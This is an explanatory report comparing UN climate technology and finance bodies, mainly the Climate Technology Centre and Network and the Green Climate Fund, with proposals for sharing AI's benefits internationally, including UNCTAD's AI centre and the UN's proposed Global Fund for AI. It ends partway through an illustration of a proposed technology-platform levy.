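# Climate technology transfer and climate funds as models for sharing the benefits of AI

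## AI benefit sharing and the climate bodies proposed as models

AI benefit sharing means deliberately spreading the gains from artificial intelligence to countries that might otherwise receive them late or not at all. The UN climate regime is an obvious precedent because its treaties have for more than thirty years committed richer countries to help poorer ones with money and technology. The regime rests on the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), or UNFCCC, and has since acquired two technology bodies and a large fund, the Green Climate Fund (GCF). Some proposals for AI use these institutions as models, while others cite them as warnings. Several draw more on global health funds than on the climate regime.

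*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The word "efforts" matters because AI also spreads passively through ordinary trade, which *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes from deliberate mechanisms. For example, a company that opens its chatbot to Kenyan customers for the revenue is selling a product, whereas a donor that pays for those customers' access is sharing benefits.

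The report by Dennis and colleagues, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published, sorts the options by stage of production:

- **Development resources** are what goes into building AI: computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Several states could, for example, fund a shared pool of computing power and open it to developers in poorer countries, much as states pooled resources for particle physics at CERN.
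- **Access to AI systems** can widen if companies charge less where incomes are lower. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, and a year of it came to at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries.
- **Financial proceeds** are the money that AI earns. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, AI companies would pledge in advance to donate part of their profits above some very high threshold, such as a tangible fraction of world economic output.

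No climate body matches any of these exactly. The GCF looks closest to the sharing of proceeds, but governments fund it from their own budgets rather than from a share of the solar or wind industry's profits.

Researchers disagree about whether AI needs such efforts at all. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's free Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models has fallen fast. Dennis and colleagues concede that benefit sharing may prove redundant if markets continue this way. But they point out that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. They also calculate that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month at the time, or 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Falling prices weaken their point about cost but not the one about infrastructure. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*,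 Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) still saw a risk at the end of 2025 that AI's current path would exclude billions of people.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), which advised the Secretary-General, issued its final report in September 2024. The Advisory Body argued for benefit sharing on grounds of development and self-determination, and proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would pool money to build AI capacity in poorer countries.

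### What the climate treaties oblige states to do

The climate regime starts from an unequal past. In the preamble to the UNFCCC, the parties note that developed countries produced the largest share of historical and current emissions, and that the developing countries' share will grow as they meet their own needs. Yu (2024), in *Technology Transfer to Support Just Transitions Towards Sustainable Development in Developing Countries*, puts the developed countries' part of all accumulated emissions at roughly 70%. (Yu's publisher, the Third World Network, argues for developing countries' interests.)

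Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, every state must act on climate change, but not equally. The full phrase in the UNFCCC adds "and respective capabilities". Developed countries should therefore take the lead both because they did more to cause the problem and because they can do more about it. The treaty does not rank these two reasons. The *Paris Agreement* of 2015 repeats the principle and adds "in the light of different national circumstances", which allows a country's share of the burden to change as its circumstances change.

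A principle takes effect, Yu explains, when developed countries accept treaty duties to support other countries' climate action, usually with finance and technology. How binding those duties are depends on the verbs used in the treaty.

| Provision | Who must act | Operative words | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 treaty, Art. 4.1(c) | All parties | "shall … promote and cooperate" | Development and spread of technologies that cut emissions |
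| 1992 treaty, Art. 4.3 | Developed countries (listed in Annex II) | "shall provide" | New and additional financial resources |
| 1992 treaty, Art. 4.5 | Developed countries (listed in Annex II) | "shall … promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate", by "all practicable steps" | Transfer of, or access to, environmentally sound technologies and know-how |
| Paris, Art. 9.1 | Developed countries | "shall provide" | Financial resources for cutting emissions and for adaptation |
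| Paris, Art. 9.2 | Other parties | "are encouraged to provide" | The same support, voluntarily |
| Paris, Art. 9.3 | Developed countries | "should continue to take the lead" | Mobilising climate finance from many sources |
| Paris, Art. 10.2 | All parties | "shall strengthen cooperative action" | Technology development and transfer |
| Paris, Art. 10.6 | No one named | "shall be provided" | Support, including money, for the technology article |

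A commitment to "provide" money can be checked by whether the money arrived, but a government that holds a trade fair for heat pumps has arguably done enough to "promote" and "facilitate" technology transfer. Article 4.5 also uses the stronger verb "finance", but "practicable" and "as appropriate" let each government judge how far it should go. Despite this weaker wording, a UNFCCC brochure from 2016 calls the two technology clauses of 1992 the basis for all technology work under the treaty.

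A plausible reason for the difference is that governments control their own budgets, whereas, as Yu points out, private owners hold most of the technologies that developing countries import. A state can therefore promise its own money more easily than a manufacturer's patents. Technology transfer, in the sense that Yu takes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, also requires far more than supplying equipment. It includes sharing know-how and experience, and the recipient's learning to choose a technology, adapt it to local conditions and reproduce it.

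The duty of developed countries to provide climate finance is limited, even where the treaties say they "shall provide" it. Article 4.3 of the UNFCCC covers the full cost of developing countries' climate reporting. For climate measures, it covers only the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of a climate-friendly option over the conventional one, and the country and the international funding body must first agree on the measures. Neither Article 4.3 nor Article 9 of the Paris Agreement sets a total amount or each donor's share. Article 9.1 describes its duty as a continuation of existing obligations. The committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner, so a donor that falls short faces questions but no penalty.

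These are still legal duties. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the climate treaties impose "binding obligations", including the commitments on finance and technology transfer, China Daily reported. The judges also found climate duties in other bodies of law, such as human rights law and the law of the sea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. However, a state can leave the treaties that contain the clauses in the table. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the UNFCCC is due in 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

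### One arm that advises and one that pays

The regime carries out these duties through two sets of institutions. Governments created the Technology Mechanism in 2010. *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Action in Developing Countries*, by the UNFCCC Technology Executive Committee (TEC), describes the mechanism as having a policy arm, the TEC itself, and an implementation arm, the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN). The CTCN gives developing countries technical assistance on request.

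The money comes through a separate financial mechanism, which Article 11 of the UNFCCC defines as a source of grants and cheap loans, "including for the transfer of technology", under the guidance of the annual conference of the treaty's parties. Its main fund is the GCF, which Climate Funds Update, in *Green Climate Fund*, calls the world's largest dedicated multilateral climate fund. Most of the budget for technology transfer is therefore in the financial mechanism rather than the Technology Mechanism. The Paris Agreement keeps this division. Article 10.5 calls on the Technology Mechanism to support innovation and on the financial mechanism to support it "through financial means".

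Suppose a country's river towns keep flooding and its government wants a warning system. Yu notes that such systems are among the technologies developing countries most often prioritise for protecting coasts and settlements. The government would ask the CTCN for help with the technology. The centre would bring in specialists to work out which rivers to monitor, which sensors and forecasting software suit local conditions, and what training the weather service needs. The country would end up with a design, some trained staff and perhaps a working prototype, but the centre would not supply the four hundred river gauges a full system might need.

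The government would turn to the Green Climate Fund (GCF) to pay for the gauges, radar and sirens. An accredited entity, which is an organisation the fund has approved to propose projects and handle its money, would write the proposal. This could be a development bank, a UN agency or a national institution. The government would confirm in writing that it had no objection, and the fund's board would then decide. If the board agreed, a grant or a cheap loan could cover up to the full cost of the project.

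The CTCN's work in Saint Kitts and Nevis is an example of advisory support. Rain is the country's only source of water, and a recent rainy season was the driest on record. According to the UNFCCC Technology Executive Committee, the CTCN helped the government combine several data sets into a drought-forecasting tool and mapped the areas most at risk. This support helps the government understand and plan for drought, while a fund would have to finance any new reservoirs.

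A country can get a sound plan from the advisory arm and still have nobody to pay for it. Developing countries have asked for training in how to match their technology priorities with sources of funding, and Yu reports that they want a link between climate policymakers and funders. An AI scheme that copied only the advisory arm would have the same funding gap from the start.

### Three things a proposal can copy

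Proposals to use climate as a model for AI can copy the structure of a climate body, the rule on who owes what to whom, or the bargain between states. They often copy only one of these, and much of the disagreement over whether climate is a good precedent arises because people have different parts of it in mind.

Structure is the easiest part to copy, because countries can set up a centre that answers requests, or a board with equal numbers of seats for developed and developing countries like the Green Climate Fund's, without anyone taking on an obligation. Dennis and colleagues suggest a global fund for AI applications that serve development, supported by voluntary contributions from AI developers, leading AI states or philanthropists. They draw on health initiatives, namely the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Coalition for Epidemic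 Preparedness Innovations. They cite climate technology transfer as a caution. Many transfers under the Clean Development Mechanism, an older scheme that gave richer countries emission credits for projects in poorer ones, came with restrictive intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt what they received.

A proposal that copied the climate rule would have to say who owes what to whom, and why. It would not need a new institution. The UNFCCC itself allows developed countries to deliver finance through bilateral and regional channels as well as through its own mechanism. Governments could similarly tax AI profits and pass the money on through their existing aid budgets. Dennis and colleagues consider this option, but they note that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's long-standing aid target of 0.7% of national income. The Windfall Clause is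 also a rule about who pays, but it applies to companies that have chosen to sign, and it is based on future profit, whereas the climate rule is based partly on past emissions.

A bargain between developed and developing countries holds the climate regime together. Under Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver finance and technology. Many developing countries have accordingly made their national climate plans conditional on support. Yu reports that 13 of 17 countries in Latin America and 11 of 16 in the Caribbean express interest in technology transfer in their plans.

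Some proposals for sharing AI's benefits offer them in return for cooperation on safety or security. Dennis and colleagues describe a "Grand Bargain" in which states gain access to AI's benefits if they join international efforts to reduce its risks. Their precedent is Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger of nuclear weapons. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might gain by sharing, likewise treats shared money and monitored access to advanced models as a way to make international agreements possible. Neither proposal needs a rule on who owes what, since each side takes part for its own advantage.

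These AI bargains also reverse the condition in Article 4.7, which protects recipients by letting them do less if support does not arrive. In the AI versions, the provider withdraws access from a recipient that does not comply. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country with public services built on foreign AI systems is open to threats of withdrawal, and that a leading state could also break its promise. They expect that schemes meant to strengthen poorer countries' technological independence will need some way to make the provider keep its promises.

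## A technology centre and network for AI

The Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) would be one of the cheapest climate bodies to copy. It runs on roughly $10 million a year, and a developing country only needs to name a contact office to use it. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, calls it "a useful model and reference point" for an AI centre in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. How much such a centre could do depends on what a country gets from the CTCN, which a single request shows best.

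### One request from start to finish

In the earlier example, a government wants to warn its river towns of floods. Its weather service must apply to the CTCN through the national designated entity, the office the government has named as its contact for climate technology. That office checks that the idea fits national plans, consults other ministries and possible funders, and emails a form to the centre.

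The centre then screens the request. The CTCN's (2026) operating manual for these offices lists four conditions: the request must offer a clear climate benefit, fit national strategies, build the country's own capacities, and include a way to monitor the results. The centre also checks that the request does not duplicate other work, promote a particular or proprietary product, or seek extra money for a large hardware installation. The weather service could ask what kind of river gauge it needs, but not for help buying four hundred gauges from a manufacturer it favours. Eligible requests still compete for priority, and those from very poor countries or small island states have an advantage.

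Next, the centre's specialists and the national office agree on a response plan that sets out the work, the expertise needed and a budget, typically up to about $300,000. The centre puts this plan out to tender within its network, which had 1,001 member organisations by July 2026. According to training slides from the CTCN (2025), a foreign bidder must bring in a local organisation or expert and give that partner at least a quarter of the budget. This leaves some experience in the country. The government that made the request plays no part in choosing the winner.

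| Step | Indicative time in the 2026 manual |
|---|---|
| Registration and screening | Just over 2 weeks |
| Writing and agreeing the response plan | 4 months |
| Preparing the tender | 1 week |
| Competitive bidding and contracting | 9.25 months |
| The work itself | 12 to 24 months |

These steps add up to about 14 months before any work starts, and the whole process takes between two and just over three years. In October 2025 the centre was still telling national offices to expect the bidding to take about six months. It can award a contract without competition in about two months, but UN rules allow this only in exceptional cases.

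Besides the design and the training, the weather service would often get a plan for raising the money. The centre publishes most of the final documents so that other countries can reuse them. It offers studies, policy advice, tools, training and planning, but it does not buy patent licences. It provides physical equipment mostly in pilot projects. In Zimbabwe, for example, one project tested a solar-powered dryer for mopane worms, which are edible caterpillars.

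### What the centre has delivered

In a draft for its annual report, the CTCN (2026) said it had received 536 requests from 117 developing countries and completed 170 projects by August 2026. Another 81 were under way, and 211 were in design or under review. Three in five of the requests it had processed were for decision-making tools and information, feasibility studies, or sector strategies. It completed 18 projects in the year to September 2026, fewer than the year before, and attributes the drop to one donor programme ending and another moving to a new phase.

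Funding limits these numbers. The centre spent $8.2 million of its $10 million budget in 2025, according to accounts that the CTCN (2026) gave its board. About $4.6 million of that spending (56%) went on technical assistance, enough for some fifteen projects if each received the usual maximum. The CTCN's *Annual Operating Plan and Budget for 2026* (2025) outlined a standard scenario of $10.8 million for the year and a more ambitious one of $15.8 million, which the board had requested. The centre now expects to spend $9.7 million, less than either.

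The centre also depends on a few contributors who give when they choose. Denmark supplied $3.7 million of the $9.8 million the centre received in 2025. By 20 August 2026, the centre had recorded no Danish payment for the year. Of the $6.9 million it had received by then, $4.9 million came from the Adaptation Fund, a separate climate fund that pays for a specific programme. For 2027, the centre expects to be $2.3 million short of money it can spend freely.

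Governments first assessed the Technology Mechanism in 2022 and are now assessing it again. According to C2ES (2025), an American climate policy think tank, the main weaknesses identified in the first assessment were limited resources, too little follow-up once assistance ends, and inadequate support for the national offices. *After Belém* (Prempeh 2026), an analysis of what the 2025 climate summit means for Africa, adds that the assessment placed gaps in countries' wider innovation systems outside the mandate of both technology bodies.

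Prempeh also objects that the UNFCCC still measures its technology work mostly by activity, such as workshops held and requests processed. The objection is fair, because a count of 170 completed projects does not show how many technologies people are now using as a result. The centre has begun asking countries for results about two years after a project closes, and it accepts that it needs better monitoring to judge its long-term effects.

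The CTCN's best recent result is in Kenya, where the Green Climate Fund approved a $96.6 million project in March 2026 to lend to farmers in local currency. The CTCN and one of its network members had written the initial concept note. The project is worth nearly twelve times what the centre spent in 2025, so a little advice can lead to a great deal of investment. But funders turned down the centre's requests for money to expand two other projects, one on hydroponics in Nigeria and one on phasing out sulphur hexafluoride, a potent greenhouse gas, in Kenya.

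### A new programme without a new fund

Governments tried to address the lack of follow-up by creating a Technology Implementation Programme at COP28, the UNFCCC's 2023 annual conference. The programme was meant to help developing countries carry out the technology plans they had already made. Governments then spent two years disagreeing about what it was, and talks in June 2025 ended without a draft decision.

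C2ES describes disputes over almost every basic feature of the programme. Some governments wanted it to coordinate existing work, while others wanted it to support projects itself. They could not agree on how long it should last, who should run it, or whether it should follow up the global stocktake, the periodic review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Some asked for dedicated money, and others pointed to the existing funds. They also disagreed about whether developing countries should contribute.

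At COP30 in Belém in November 2025, governments finally adopted the programme, which will run until at least 2034. Dhungana (2026) reported for the UNFCCC secretariat, in *Outcomes of the Belém Climate Change Conference November 2025*, that they also extended the centre's term to the end of 2041 and revised its functions. The programme includes annual global dialogues from 2027, a ministerial meeting in 2028 and a formal review in 2034. According to Prempeh, it has no funding channel of its own and relies on voluntary contributions through existing institutions. Negotiators also weakened the text on results by replacing the "monitoring and evaluation indicators" in an earlier draft with "methodologies".

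The centre therefore has more work but no assured funding for it. It already holds five regional forums a year, which often takes resources away from other priorities, and expects the programme's regional dialogues to add to this work.

The Belém decision also opened a competition to host the centre. The UNFCCC's *Host of the Climate Technology Centre* lists two shortlisted bids, one from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a joint bid from the UN's industrial development and project services agencies. A draft decision that the UNFCCC published in June 2026 names UNEP as host for five years, with two possible renewals. Ipieca (2026), an oil and gas industry association, reported that governments had agreed on UNEP and on involving the climate funds in future technology workplans.

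Countries were due to formally adopt the host at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. They failed to agree on the conference's main political text but adopted many other items in the closing session, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on climate finance, on which the technology programme depends.

### Patents, skills and money

Governments have argued since the 1990s about what keeps climate technology from spreading, and the Belém decisions did not settle the matter. Many developing countries regard intellectual property as a barrier and the treaty duty on technology transfer as a real obligation. Prempeh explains that they are suspicious when richer countries stress "enabling environments", meaning the laws, regulation and patent protection that attract investors. They think this emphasis shifts the duty from the provider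 to the recipient.

The opposing argument is that a free patent does little for a country that lacks the engineers or the money to use it. Much of Prempeh's evidence supports this, although Prempeh argues for stronger transfer duties. In most African markets, links between universities, standards bodies, utilities and start-ups are weak. In several of the continent's largest economies, debt service takes more than half of government revenue. Countries' requests to the CTCN also suggest that they lack information and planning. But the requests are poor evidence about patents. The centre screens out requests that promote proprietary products and does not offer licences, so a government with a patent problem has little reason to apply.

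The two barriers probably matter at different stages. A country needs skills and finance to use a technology at all, while intellectual property has more effect on whether it can go on to modify or manufacture it. The restrictive clauses in Clean Development Mechanism projects, which Dennis and colleagues cite as a caution, often hindered modification. A country that wants its own solar industry will object to such a clause, while one that mainly wants cheap electricity may not.

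With AI, patents matter less than secrecy. A patent holder must publish how the invention works, and a government can in some circumstances license others to use it without the owner's consent. The most valuable part of an advanced AI model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Companies with closed models keep the weights on their own servers as trade secrets, so a government would not obtain them by overriding patents. Contract terms could also repeat the problem of the Clean Development Mechanism. For example, a hospital might get cheap access to a model under a licence that forbids retraining it on local patients' records, and then find that the model works badly for those patients.

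### The AI centre that UNCTAD proposes

UNCTAD suggests creating an AI centre to help countries that lack the skills to use AI. Much AI software and data is free to download, but people need programming, statistics and knowledge of their own field to use it. Technology companies and developed countries have most of these skills. The centre would give technical assistance fitted to local needs and connect countries with a network of experts, as the CTCN does. It could build on existing bodies such as the AI research centre that works under UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency.

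Suppose a health ministry wants software that can sort clinic notes in a local language. The AI centre would find specialists to compare the available models, test them on real notes, train the ministry's staff and write a plan for running the system. The ministry would still have to find computers and pay the electricity bill.

UNCTAD separately recommends addressing the shortage of computing power with a shared facility modelled on CERN. It notes that AI computing is easier to spread across several sites than a particle accelerator is. UNCTAD describes the assistance centre only briefly and does not say who would host it, who would pay for it or how it would choose among requests. The CTCN's record suggests that the answers would largely determine how useful the centre was.

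Other proposals cover parts of the same ground:

- **The Frontier AI Collaborative** is an earlier and more ambitious idea. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested it in 2023, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, as an international partnership of governments and companies that would give more countries access to cutting-edge AI. It would supply the technology itself, whereas the CTCN mainly supplies advice about technology.
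- **The Advisory Body's capacity development network**, from its 2024 report, would link UN-affiliated centres that offer training, computing power and data. It resembles the network half of the CTCN, with some shared resources added.
- **The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building** has UN support and is the furthest along. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it by July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).
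- **Regional pools of GPUs**, the chips that do most AI computing, came up at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies use such pools to give every country a basic level of computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported on 24 November.

The nominations for the UN-supported network show that countries are willing to offer help, but not that anyone has received it. A network of this kind can also end up teaching whatever its members teach well. The CTCN guards against this by starting from a country's request, though this makes its procedure slow. The GPU pools would supply the hardware that the CTCN leaves out, but somebody would have to buy the chips, and the summit only urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more.

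*UNFCCC Technology Mechanism Initiative on AI for Climate Action* (Ferraz da Silva, 2026) outlines the Technology Mechanism's #AI4ClimateAction initiative. The initiative uses AI for climate work in developing countries, but it is not a model for sharing AI's benefits.

### What an AI centre could hand over

"Transferring AI" can mean several different things, and a centre that answers requests on a CTCN-sized budget could deliver only some of them.

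| What a country might want | Main obstacle | What a request-based centre could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and advice | Too few specialists | Provide it directly |
| Open models, whose weights anyone can download | Skills, local data and computers to run them | Choose a model, adapt it and train staff to maintain it |
| API access, a paid connection to a model on a company's servers | Recurring cost, and the company's power to change its terms | Pay for a trial and help negotiate a contract |
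| Weights of closed models | Trade secrecy and security limits | Almost nothing |
| Chips and data centres | Price, electricity and export rules | Plan the purchase, but not pay for it |

If an advanced GPU costs about $30,000, a project's entire $300,000 budget would buy ten, leaving nothing for power, cooling or staff. API access to a model is cheaper. At the $18 a month that Dennis and colleagues calculated for moderate use, the same sum would give about 1,400 people access for a year. That could be worthwhile for a country's doctors or agricultural advisers, but access would have to be paid for every year, and the CTCN's projects are designed to be temporary.

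Training and open models suit the CTCN's method best. A team can adapt an open model to a local language once, publish the result and train local people to maintain it. Unlike with an API, the recipient also keeps a working copy if its relationship with the provider breaks down.

An AI centre would need to change two of the CTCN's practices, starting with its rule against requests that promote proprietary products. The rule makes sense for flood gauges, which many firms sell, but some of the strongest AI models are available only from the company that made them. Applying the rule strictly would push countries towards open models even where a closed one did the job better. Without the rule, the centre could end up promoting the products of a few large companies. A reasonable compromise would be to let countries request help with a task, such as sorting clinic notes, and to test open and closed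 models on that task before choosing one.

The other is the 14-month wait. A river gauge that suited a government when it applied will still suit it when the contractor arrives, but an AI model may have several cheaper successors by then. An AI centre could keep a list of pre-approved contractors and leave the choice of model until the work begins.

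## A global fund for AI

An advice centre cannot supply computers, so buying them would take a fund, such as the Global Fund for AI that the Advisory Body proposed. Secretary-General António Guterres has since outlined a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The Green Climate Fund (GCF) has been raising money from governments since 2014, so its record gives some idea of what an AI fund could expect.

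### How the Green Climate Fund raises money

The Green Climate Fund depends on voluntary pledges, which governments announce at a conference it holds every four or five years. A pledge becomes firm only when the government signs a contribution agreement, and it can then take up to nine years to pay. According to Climate Funds Update, governments have pledged $10.6 billion for 2024 to 2027, hardly more than the roughly $10 billion they pledged in each of the two earlier rounds. They had confirmed $9.6 billion of this amount by January 2026.

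Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Japan account for about two-thirds of current pledges to the fund, so a change of government in one country can leave a large shortfall. This has already happened with the United States. It pledged $3 billion in 2014 and paid $2 billion, and the Biden administration later promised another $3 billion. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid. The United States gave up its seat on the fund's board in January 2026.

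Slow payment limits what a fund can approve, even when donors keep their promises. Donors eventually confirmed every pledge to the Green Climate Fund for 2020 to 2023, but so little of the money was due to arrive in time that the fund approved $1.4 billion of projects in 2022 instead of the $2.5 billion it wanted.

Developed countries hold only half of the board's 24 seats, and donors cannot reserve their contributions for a favoured country or project.

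### From proposal to payment

The government in the earlier example, which needs four hundred river gauges, would go through these steps:

1. An accredited entity writes the proposal, with the government's consent. The GCF accredits organisations after checking how they manage money and whether they protect people and the environment.
2. The fund's staff review the proposal, aiming to finish within nine months, and an independent technical panel assesses it.
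3. The board decides at one of its three meetings a year.
4. The fund and the entity sign a legal agreement, after which payments can begin. In 2025, 70% of newly approved projects reached this agreement in under six months.

The government could also seek accreditation for a body of its own, such as a ministry or a national development bank. The GCF calls this direct access, which is meant to let countries receive money without going through a foreign institution. About two-thirds of the 158 accredited entities are direct access entities, but they handle only 20% of the approved funding. International bodies handle the rest, and five of them, led by the Asian Development Bank, handle more than a third of all approved funding. Fewer than half of all accredited entities have ever had a project approved.

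The GCF simplified accreditation in October 2025 after years of complaints about its length and complexity. Applicants now face fewer checks at the start, no longer have to renew their status every five years, and should get a review within nine months. Sceptics pointed out that this would do little for the many national bodies that are already accredited but have no projects. The reform also removed the requirement that entities seeking renewal show they were moving their whole portfolio away from fossil fuels.

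### Approvals run years ahead of payments

By the end of 2025 the Green Climate Fund (GCF) had approved $19.4 billion for 336 projects and paid out $6.2 billion, or 32%. Some gap is normal because projects take years to build. But the GCF had paid out less by the end of 2025 than it had approved by the end of 2020, so payments were at least five years behind approvals.

The fund has done better at directing money to countries and purposes that private investors neglect. Investors have less reason to fund a sea wall, which mostly prevents losses, than a solar farm, which earns money. The fund therefore aims to split its spending equally between adapting to climate change and cutting emissions (mitigation), measured in grant equivalents, which count only the part of a cheap loan that amounts to a gift. Adaptation gets 59% on this measure. The least developed countries, small island states and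 African states receive 65% of the adaptation money, above the fund's target of at least half.

The fund's results are harder to establish. The GCF expects its projects to avoid 3.3 billion tonnes of emissions and reach 1.6 billion people, but these are forecasts. In 2018 its Independent Evaluation Unit found significant shortcomings in how the fund measured results. The board adopted a new system in 2021, which applies only to projects submitted since mid-2022. In its 2019 review, the unit urged the fund to become "faster, better and smarter" and to give adaptation a larger share. In 2021 the unit recommended major changes to the GCF's targeted calls for proposals, some of which had produced little. One call for private-sector projects drew 350 initial ideas and has four active projects today. The unit's next full review is due in early 2027.

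Running a fund also costs money. The Green Climate Fund had 331 staff at the end of 2025 and has an administrative budget of $132 million for 2026. Four years of spending at that rate would use up more than half of a $1 billion AI fund.

The GCF is also a small part of climate finance. In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, a total that includes bilateral aid, development bank loans and some private investment. By the OECD's count, they reached that goal in 2022, two years late. The GCF paid out about $1 billion in 2025, about 1% of the annual goal.

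At the 2024 climate summit in Baku, governments set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035. They also agreed to triple the multilateral climate funds' yearly payments from their 2022 level by 2030. The GCF paid out roughly $0.8 billion in 2022 and plans to pay at most $1.2 billion a year through 2028, so it is not yet on course to triple its payments.

### The UN's design for an AI fund

The Advisory Body wanted its Global Fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". It found that no existing fund had both the size and the mandate to do this. The UN's pooled funds had little expertise in AI, struggled to raise private money and did not always pay anyone outside the UN. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat on the Advisory Body, warned against repeating the climate experience.

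Governments responded cautiously. In paragraph 63 of the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. They asked him to take the Advisory Body's recommendation into account, but the text, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, does not commit anyone to creating a fund or paying into one.

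Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), also known by its document number, A/79/966. He sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity:

- **Tier 0 (AI nascent):** unreliable internet and electricity, very few specialists and usually no national AI strategy.
- **Tier 1 (AI experimenters):** basic computing power in universities or government, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming.
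- **Tier 2 (AI ready):** medium-sized data centres, stronger university courses and a few start-ups.
- **Tier 3 (AI-enabled):** wide use of AI in business and public services.
- **Tier 4 (AI developers):** the ability to train large models from scratch.

The fund would concentrate on the bottom two tiers, where private investors see little chance of a return. It would mainly aim to give every country a minimum AI capacity, meaning basic skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international collaboration. A tier 0 country might get a small local data centre topped up with rented cloud computing, a national AI centre, and training for people to adapt existing models rather than build a rival to ChatGPT.

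Later evidence supports this modest aim. The UN's scientific panel on AI concluded in November 2026 that countries can benefit without developing frontier models, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Narrower tools have already brought documented gains in health and agriculture. The panel also found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, a good reason to fund local data and testing as well as chips.

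An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipients, would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. Guterres suggests that the fund could pay out quickly and close once it meets its goals.

A closing date would stop the fund from continuing after it had served its purpose, but countries would still need to replace computers and pay for cloud services. According to the United Nations report, countries that reach tier 1 will find it easier to get development loans. Those loans would have to cover costs that grants used to cover, and many of these countries already have heavy debts.

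### Health funds as the main model

A/79/966 features two models for raising and paying out money, both from health: the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the AIDS fund) and Gavi's vaccine bonds. It uses climate finance mainly as a warning about fragmentation, because so many separate green and climate funds exist. Guterres also cites experience from climate and health as evidence that a coordination platform helps. The platform he proposes would let funders share plans and avoid paying for the same thing twice, but it would hold no money.

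| | Green Climate Fund | AIDS fund | Proposed Global Fund for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly developed countries, voluntarily | Mostly governments, with some foundations and companies, voluntarily | Governments and philanthropies, voluntarily, and possibly technology companies |
| Who decides | Board of 24, half from developing countries | Board of donor and recipient governments, charities, companies, foundations and affected communities | Steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients' representatives |
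| How countries get money | Through an accredited entity, with the government's consent | A national committee of government and other groups applies | By proposal, possibly through a similar national committee |
| Lifetime | No end date | No end date | Limited, with two to four years for the initial group of countries |

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, over ten times as much as the GCF, though it started more than a decade earlier. The Global Fund's *Global Fund Report Shows Countries Fought to Protect Essential Health Services* (2026) credits the partnership with helping to save 72 million lives. The fund ties payments to results, so a country that misses its targets may get less. National committees design the programmes, so the fund doesn't rely on accredited intermediaries as the GCF does.

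Results are easier to define in health than in AI. A clinic can count the patients it treats for HIV, and doctors know what the treatment does for them. Guterres would tie AI payments to milestones such as a national strategy, a minimum of computing power or a number of trained specialists. But a government can publish a strategy without acting on it, and he acknowledges in his report that many countries with AI strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out. The fund would do better to pay for services that people use, such as a crop-advice system that farmers still consult a year after its launch.

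Recipients would have representatives on the steering committee, but Guterres does not promise them half the seats, so the governance is weaker in this respect than the GCF's, which does. UN bodies would also sit on the committee, though they are likely candidates to carry out the projects. The UN Development Programme already runs 41 GCF projects, more than any other entity.

Gavi's bonds let it spend donors' pledges before the donors pay them. Governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds that those future payments will repay. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. Similar bonds could pay for a data centre that a country needs now, but only if governments bind themselves for a decade or more, because voluntary yearly gifts would give an AI fund no secure income to borrow against.

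### How far the money would go

An equal split among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable shows the scale. This is only an illustration, since the fund would start with a smaller group:

- $1 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $11 million per state
- $3 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $33 million per state

Each state's share would have to last two to four years, which leaves between about $3 million and $16 million a year. A share of $11 million would come to roughly $1,000 per inhabitant in Tuvalu and about eight cents in Ethiopia. There is some case for an equal split, because Guterres expects the minimum capacity to be of similar size in most countries at first, and a small computing centre costs about the same everywhere. But such a centre would serve Tuvalu's whole government and only a small part of Ethiopia's.

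Guterres hopes to supplement ordinary donations with a voluntary levy. A group of large technology platforms would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. As a second illustration, raising $1 billion would require:

- at 0.01%, $10 trillion of transactions
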